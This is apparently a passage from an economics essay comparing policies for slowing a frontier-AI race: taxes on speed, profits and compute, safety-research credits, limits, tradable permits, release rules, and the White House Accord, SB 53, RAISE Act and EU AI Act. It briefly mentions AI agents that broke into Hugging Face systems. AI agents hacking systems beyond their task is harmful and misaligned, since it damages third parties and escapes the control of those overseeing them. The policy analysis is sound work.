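Liability makes a developer pay after an accident. Governments can also act beforehand by taxing activities that make accidents more likely, paying for safety work, or setting limits that apply to every developer. None of these requires developers to agree among themselves.

### A tax on speed

A Pigouvian tax on a race would charge each developer the cost of the catastrophe risk that each month of earlier arrival adds for everyone else. The sums here are derived from Gan's stopping conditions for three developers and are not Gan's own results.

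As before, V is the amount by which the cumulative hazard falls when all developers take one month longer. A developer that waits alone gains only V/3 and gives up 2.75% of its stake, which is everything it stands to gain. If the government charges it t for each month of earlier arrival, waiting costs it only 2.75% − t, so it stops slowing down when

V = 3 × (2.75% − t)

The charge t could be set equal to the external risk at the pace that is best for the group, where V is 0.25%. One developer's extra month of speed raises the hazard by V/3, and its two rivals each lose that fraction of their stakes. The charge is then two thirds of 0.25%, or about 0.17% of a developer's stake. With N developers, it is r(N−1)/N. A developer with a stake of $300 billion would pay $500 million for each month.

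| Charge per month of earlier arrival | Developers stop when V is |
|---|---|
| None | 8.25% |
| Fixed, 0.17% of the stake | 7.75% |
| Equal to the actual external risk | 2.75% |
| Fixed, 2.67% of the stake | 0.25% |

The first charge hardly slows the race because it is far too small at racing speed, where going a month faster imposes a loss of 5.5% of a stake on the two rivals. A charge that tracks the actual external risk makes each developer account for all the danger it creates for the group. In Gan's model, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 33%.

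But 33% is still far above the 6% under the common rule, because a tax on harm doesn't remove the incentive for business stealing. Each month of speed still gains a developer 2.5% of its stake at its rivals' expense. To remove that incentive too, a fixed charge has to be about 2.67%, or $8 billion a month in the example.

A fixed charge of this size could also make a developer too slow. If one developer falls two years behind its rivals, it loses about 42% of its stake but saves charges worth 64% of it, so it gains. The government could prevent this by charging only for arrival before a target date. Any charge above 2.67% would then have the same effect, and the tax would be little different from a fine for breaking a common rule.

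These charges cover only developers' losses. If a catastrophe would harm the public ten times as much as it would harm the three developers together, each developer that speeds up does 32 units of external harm for every unit it does to itself, with 2 falling on its rivals and 30 on the public. A tax based on the rivals' losses would cover a sixteenth of the external harm.

### Taxing profits

A tax on all profits would not slow the race in this model. A 20% tax would shrink the prize and the earnings from ordinary business by the same 20%, so the developer would choose the same speed as before. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would make large AI companies pay a one-time tax in shares to start a public wealth fund. Such a tax could give the public part of the gains from AI, but it would give developers little reason to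 slow down.

A tax on unusually high profits would weaken the contest. In Gan's example, a surviving business is worth 1 and the prize is worth another 3. If a tax reduced the prize to 1, the prize's share of the total at stake would fall from one half to one quarter. At one quarter, Gan's calculation gives a research share of 8.4% and a 48.7% probability of catastrophe. The tax would thus do more than the small charge on speed, and nobody would have to measure the danger. But it would work only if developers believed a future government would collect it, and they would have years to move their profits abroad.

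### What the government could measure

Nobody can observe how many months earlier a developer finishes, because nobody knows when it would otherwise have finished. In practice, a tax needs a base that an official can check. Faivre and Cen compare three of the bases below: use of models, purchases of computing power, and electricity.

| Tax base | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model, for example per token | Harm that grows with use | Most training, and developers' internal use |
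| Purchases of computing power | Training and use | Developers that own their data centres |
| Electricity at data centres | All computing done there | The difference between AI and other computing |
| Releases | Harm from models on the market | Danger during training and internal testing |
| Measured risk | The harm itself | Whatever the assessors cannot see |

The government could extend the tax on purchases to computing that a developer does in its own data centres. This tax would have to be a fixed amount per unit of computing, because no sale takes place. It would still tax computing for safety research at the same rate as computing for capability research. A tax on releases would miss accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, in which most of the agents ran an unreleased model.

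In theory, a tax should be based on measured risk, but Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of a catastrophe inherently speculative. If one assessor gives a model a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $100 billion of damage and another gives it 1 in 100, a tax equal to the expected damage would be $100 million by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. Developers would also have a strong reason to look for the more lenient assessor.

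Faivre and Cen also see reason to tax AI to compensate people who bear its costs and to pay for oversight. A tax that pays for oversight doesn't have to match the harm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive up to $10 million in the 2026 budget, and a tax of 0.1% on $100 billion of computing would raise ten times as much. Congress can also pass tax laws through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other laws can need 60 of the 100 votes there.

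### Whether dearer computing makes AI safer

A tax on computing power makes both safety and capability research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this helps. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning a prize, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Their formula for the odds of avoiding a disaster is

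s = A × X^α / p^θ

Here X is the computing power spent on safety and p is the model's performance. Performance grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power β. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. For identical developers, a higher price of computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

For example, let α and β both be 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling the computing power for both purposes lowers the odds of safety by 16%, because the gain in performance outweighs the gain in safety. Making computing more expensive therefore helps. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19%, so making computing more expensive does harm. Jensen and colleagues assume values of θ rather than measure them, so their model gives a condition for the tax to work but does not show that the condition holds.

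They also considered subsidising one developer's computing. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, since the developer may spend it on performance. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely because rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can be careful without falling behind. This result depends on a fixed prize. If better performance also made the prize bigger, the leader would have a reason to keep pursuing it. The policy would also create a near-monopoly and leave its customers worse off.

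Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising the developer most worried about danger typically improves safety when that developer is much more worried than its rivals, but often reduces safety when the difference is small.

### Tax credits for safety research

A narrower subsidy could pay only for safety work. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a tax credit for AI safety research, incentives for customers who buy secure products, and a rule requiring unsafe developers to repay tax benefits, with the money going to public safety projects. They argue that such incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. This matters to governments that fear falling behind China.

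A credit is well suited to knowledge spillovers. In the earlier example, a research project costs a developer 10 and saves it 8, while two rivals that copy the method save 5 each. A 25% credit lowers the developer's cost to 7.5, so the project goes ahead. Taxpayers pay the other 2.5, and the total saving of 18 exceeds the full cost of 10 by 8.

The credit also pays for research that developers would have done anyway. If a developer already spends 100 on safety and a 25% credit persuades it to spend 110, taxpayers pay 27.5 for 10 of additional research. Limiting the credit to spending above a past level would reduce this waste. The tax office would still have to decide what counts as safety research. Many methods make a model both safer and more useful, and developers would claim the credit for as much of their work as possible.

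### Prices or limits

A government that can measure an activity still has to choose between taxing it and limiting it. In "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974), Martin Weitzman compared the two options for cases where companies know their costs better than the regulator does. Under a tax, the regulator sets the price but can't be sure how much of the activity companies will do. A limit fixes that amount, but the cost of meeting it is uncertain.

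Suppose a regulator wants developers to test models before release. The benefit of another month of testing starts at 26 and falls by 4 each month, while the cost starts at 6 and rises by 1. Both equal 10 after four months, so the regulator can either require four months of testing or charge developers 10 for each month short of four.

Now suppose each month of testing costs 2 more than the regulator expected. The best amount of testing is then 3.6 months. The four-month rule is close to that, but a developer facing the charge tests for only two months. The resulting loss is 0.4 under the rule and 6.4 under the charge.

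A charge can also come closer than a limit to the best amount. If the benefit starts at 12 and falls by 0.5 a month, and the cost starts at 2 and rises by 2, they again meet at four months. When costs are 2 higher than expected, the best amount is 3.2 months, and the charge leads to three. Weitzman's rule is therefore to set a limit when benefits change more steeply than costs, and a charge when costs change more steeply.

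Gan's inputs fit the first case. Each extra month of delay loses the group 0.25% at any pace, while the benefit of an extra month falls from 8.3% at racing speed to 0.25% at the pace that is best for the group. A limit is also the better choice if danger rises sharply once models pass some level of capability, but the regulator would need to know roughly where that level is.

### Tradable permits

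Tradable permits combine a limit with a price. A government could cap the total computing power used for training, divide permits for that amount among developers and let them trade. If one developer would earn 5 from another unit and a second would lose 3 by giving one up, they could trade at a price of 4. Both would gain 1, and total computing power would stay the same. Governments have used this method to reduce air pollution cheaply.

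Tradable permits work for pollution where a ton of smoke does the same damage whoever emits it. A unit of training computation may be much more dangerous at the most advanced developer, which would often pay the most for permits and could also buy them to keep them from its rivals. The leader would then move faster even though total computing was capped. Separate limits for each developer would prevent this, but would give up the savings from trading permits.

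### Release dates and minimum standards

Rules can also govern when developers release AI systems. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint labelled preliminary, models two developers whose products become better and safer with time. In the model, the first to release gets more than half the market.

In an example that fits Qi's formulas, quality runs from 0 to 1, and each month of work closes about 10% of the remaining gap to 1. Customers value a model at its quality, and the harm from a release is the square of the gap at that time. Developers discount the future at 1% a month, and the first to release gets 60% of the market.

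| Situation | First release after | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One developer, no rival | 24 months | 0.91 |
| Two rivals, no policy | 7 months | 0.51 |
| Two rivals, tax equal to the harm | 12 months | 0.69 |
| Best for society | 26 months | 0.93 |

The tax closes only about a quarter of the gap between 7 and 26 months, since releasing first still wins customers from the rival. A minimum standard of 0.93 would close all of it, because neither developer could release anything below it. Qi writes that both developers release at the early date, but with these numbers the second does better by waiting until month 24, so the rush affects the first release more than the second.

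Qi claims that a compulsory wait between finishing a model and releasing it makes models worse. Qi assumes that developers stop improving a model once they announce it, and concludes that they would announce earlier to make up for the wait. This does not seem to follow from the stated assumptions. A wait of fixed length postpones every release equally, so it gives developers no new reason to announce early, and its only effect would be that customers get the same product later. In practice, a wait could help if developers used the time to find and fix faults, which Qi's assumptions rule out.

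A minimum standard needs a measure of quality that developers can't easily game. Qi notes that European bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for technical standards under the EU's AI Act, and that an undefined standard may amount to a delay.

### Testing first, then approval

A regulator and a developer may also disagree about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a single developer that is more optimistic than society. The developer can release a model to everyone at once or first try it on a limited group, which the paper calls beta testing.

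A tax on the harm that actually occurs may not stop a developer that expects less harm than the regulator does. Suppose a model is worth 50 to its users, and the regulator expects it to cause 80 of harm to other people, but the developer expects 20. The developer goes ahead because it expects to gain 30 after paying the tax, while the regulator expects society to lose 30. Liability has the same weakness, even if the developer can pay every claim.

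The regulator could instead charge 80 in advance. This would stop a full release, but it wouldn't produce a test of the right size. An optimistic developer thinks its AI model will probably prove safe, so it puts a higher value on finding out and tests on too many people. In one version of the economic model, a test on 10,000 people is sure to reveal the danger and a test on 2,500 has a 50% chance. If 2,500 is the best size and the developer thinks the ratio of benefits to costs is twice what it really is, it will choose 10,000.

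The regulator could in principle correct the tax for the developer's optimism, but the developer would then pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour direct rules. The regulator decides whether the model needs a test and how many people may take part, then approves or forbids a wider release after seeing the results. The regulator doesn't have to know what the developer believes, because an optimistic developer will use all the licences the rule allows. The rule also works when the developer couldn't pay for a large accident.

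The model measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so the rule is best only if the regulator is right. It includes just one developer, so it leaves out any race between developers. It also assumes that the developer can withdraw an AI system after a bad test, which is possible for a service on the developer's own computers but not for published weights. If withdrawal is impossible, the regulator can only allow or forbid the release at the start.

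Other models differ on how fast to adopt a technology while its dangers are unclear. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found reasons to delay when knowledge about a possible disaster comes with time. Gans (2024) found that faster adoption can be better when people learn about the harm by using the technology and can still reverse course. A limited test is a compromise, since it allows learning from use while exposing fewer people.

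### Required safety work and the race

A common rule could require every developer to do more safety research without regulating how fast they develop AI. Gan calculated the effect of such a rule in a race between three developers.

| Computing power for safety | Research share in the race | Catastrophe in the race | Catastrophe with a common limit on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
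| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Requiring developers to spend 25% on safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 21 percentage points. But developers also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, the most the rule allows. This shortens the dangerous period from 18 months to about 16, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates.

Developers speed up because another month of delay removes less danger when safety knowledge is better, while the prize for arriving early stays the same. Gan found the same response when safety research became more productive instead of more plentiful. If research were 25% more productive and developers kept their speed, the probability would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%.

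In this model, a tax credit that produces more safety research would reduce the danger, but developers would use part of the benefit to move faster. Even with no reward for arriving first and a quarter of computing power going to safety, the probability would be 8.2%, twice as high as with a common limit on research.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

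The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four promises. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, and so will an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

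Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not name a common auditor or a single way of testing. The companies will meet regularly to set standards. They wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Gan thinks the Accord won't slow the race, because every developer can still choose its research share and gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits might lead to more safety work, but the figures for the 25% requirement give an idea of how large the increase could be. Turning the four promises into law would make them binding but wouldn't slow the race either. Gan adds that the model doesn't measure how well monitoring and oversight work.

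The Accord may do more about smaller accidents, which Gan's model leaves out. Its promise to prevent unintended hacking addresses the kind of harm that OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The Accord will do less for the industry's collective reputation, because companies don't have to publish the audits, and a hospital that can't see the results can't tell a careful developer from a careless one.

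### Laws in the United States and Europe

Unlike the Accord, several laws carry penalties. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents within 15 days, though Qi notes that it requires no test of quality. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety plans, and generally to report incidents within 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

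Both laws mainly address the shortage of information. Other developers can learn from reported incidents if the state passes on enough detail, and customers can compare published plans. A developer that follows its own plan may still release a dangerous model quickly.

The 2025 versions of two California bills addressed AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would shift costs to victims if the certifiers were lenient. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct. A register can expose bad auditors, but developers would still choose and pay them.

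The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test these models itself and order providers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, several hundred times the maximum in New York.

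| Measure | Penalty | External cost it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | None in its text | Accidents and break-ins |
| California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Knowledge that companies keep to themselves |
| New York's RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of revenue or €15 million | Harm to the public, theft of models, missing knowledge |

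None of these measures directly limits how fast developers may work or removes the reward for being first. Compulsory testing in the EU can delay a release there, which reduces the reward for rushing a model to that market. But a developer can keep training during the delay and release the model elsewhere.

### How to set a tax or limit without knowing the danger

The strongest objection to a speed limit is that nobody knows what it should be. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 75%, the best common rule in Gan's model allows a research share of 0.06%. At 25%, it allows 0.72%, or 12 times as much. A tax has the same problem, since the fixed charge that would bring developers to the group's best pace is 2.67% of the stake at the higher probability and about 0.5% at the lower. A rule could start from something more certain, such as a test that a model must pass, and become stricter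 as evidence accumulates.

### Who writes the rules, and who can afford them

Companies know the most about their models, so regulators need their advice. But companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a complete framework for federal regulation that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, the same week that Sam Altman met leaders of Congress. The framework would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

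In August, the White House held talks on regulation with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement. A private rulebook makes regulatory capture harder to detect, since outsiders can't compare what the companies asked for with what they got.

Smaller companies also find it harder to pay for audits and legal advice. Faivre and Cen think taxes are easier on them because every company already keeps accounts and files tax returns. Rules can exempt companies below a certain size or amount of computing power, as the EU's extra obligations do in effect. But a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and a small developer can still build a dangerous model.

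Driving out smaller competitors might slow the race, since the danger in Gan's main case is lower with two racing developers than with three. Qi also finds that more competitors make the rush worse. But customers would face higher prices and less choice, so a government that relied on reduced competition would be trading one loss to society for another.

### Moving abroad

A tax or limit in one country may also move the activity elsewhere. Faivre and Cen warn that developers could train models wherever taxes are lowest. A tax on sales to local customers is harder to escape than a tax on local data centres, because the developer owes it no matter where it trained the model. The EU's rules likewise cover foreign companies that offer their models in Europe.

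Sales-based rules don't reach a developer that serves other markets or keeps its best model for itself. Suppose a common rule binds two of Gan's three developers and the third stays at a research share of 50%. The formula for the shared hazard then gives a probability of catastrophe of about 39%, compared with 75% if none are bound and 6% if all three are. Two countries that each host a developer are therefore in much the same position as the developers. Each gains when the other adopts the rule but may be tempted to exempt its own developer.
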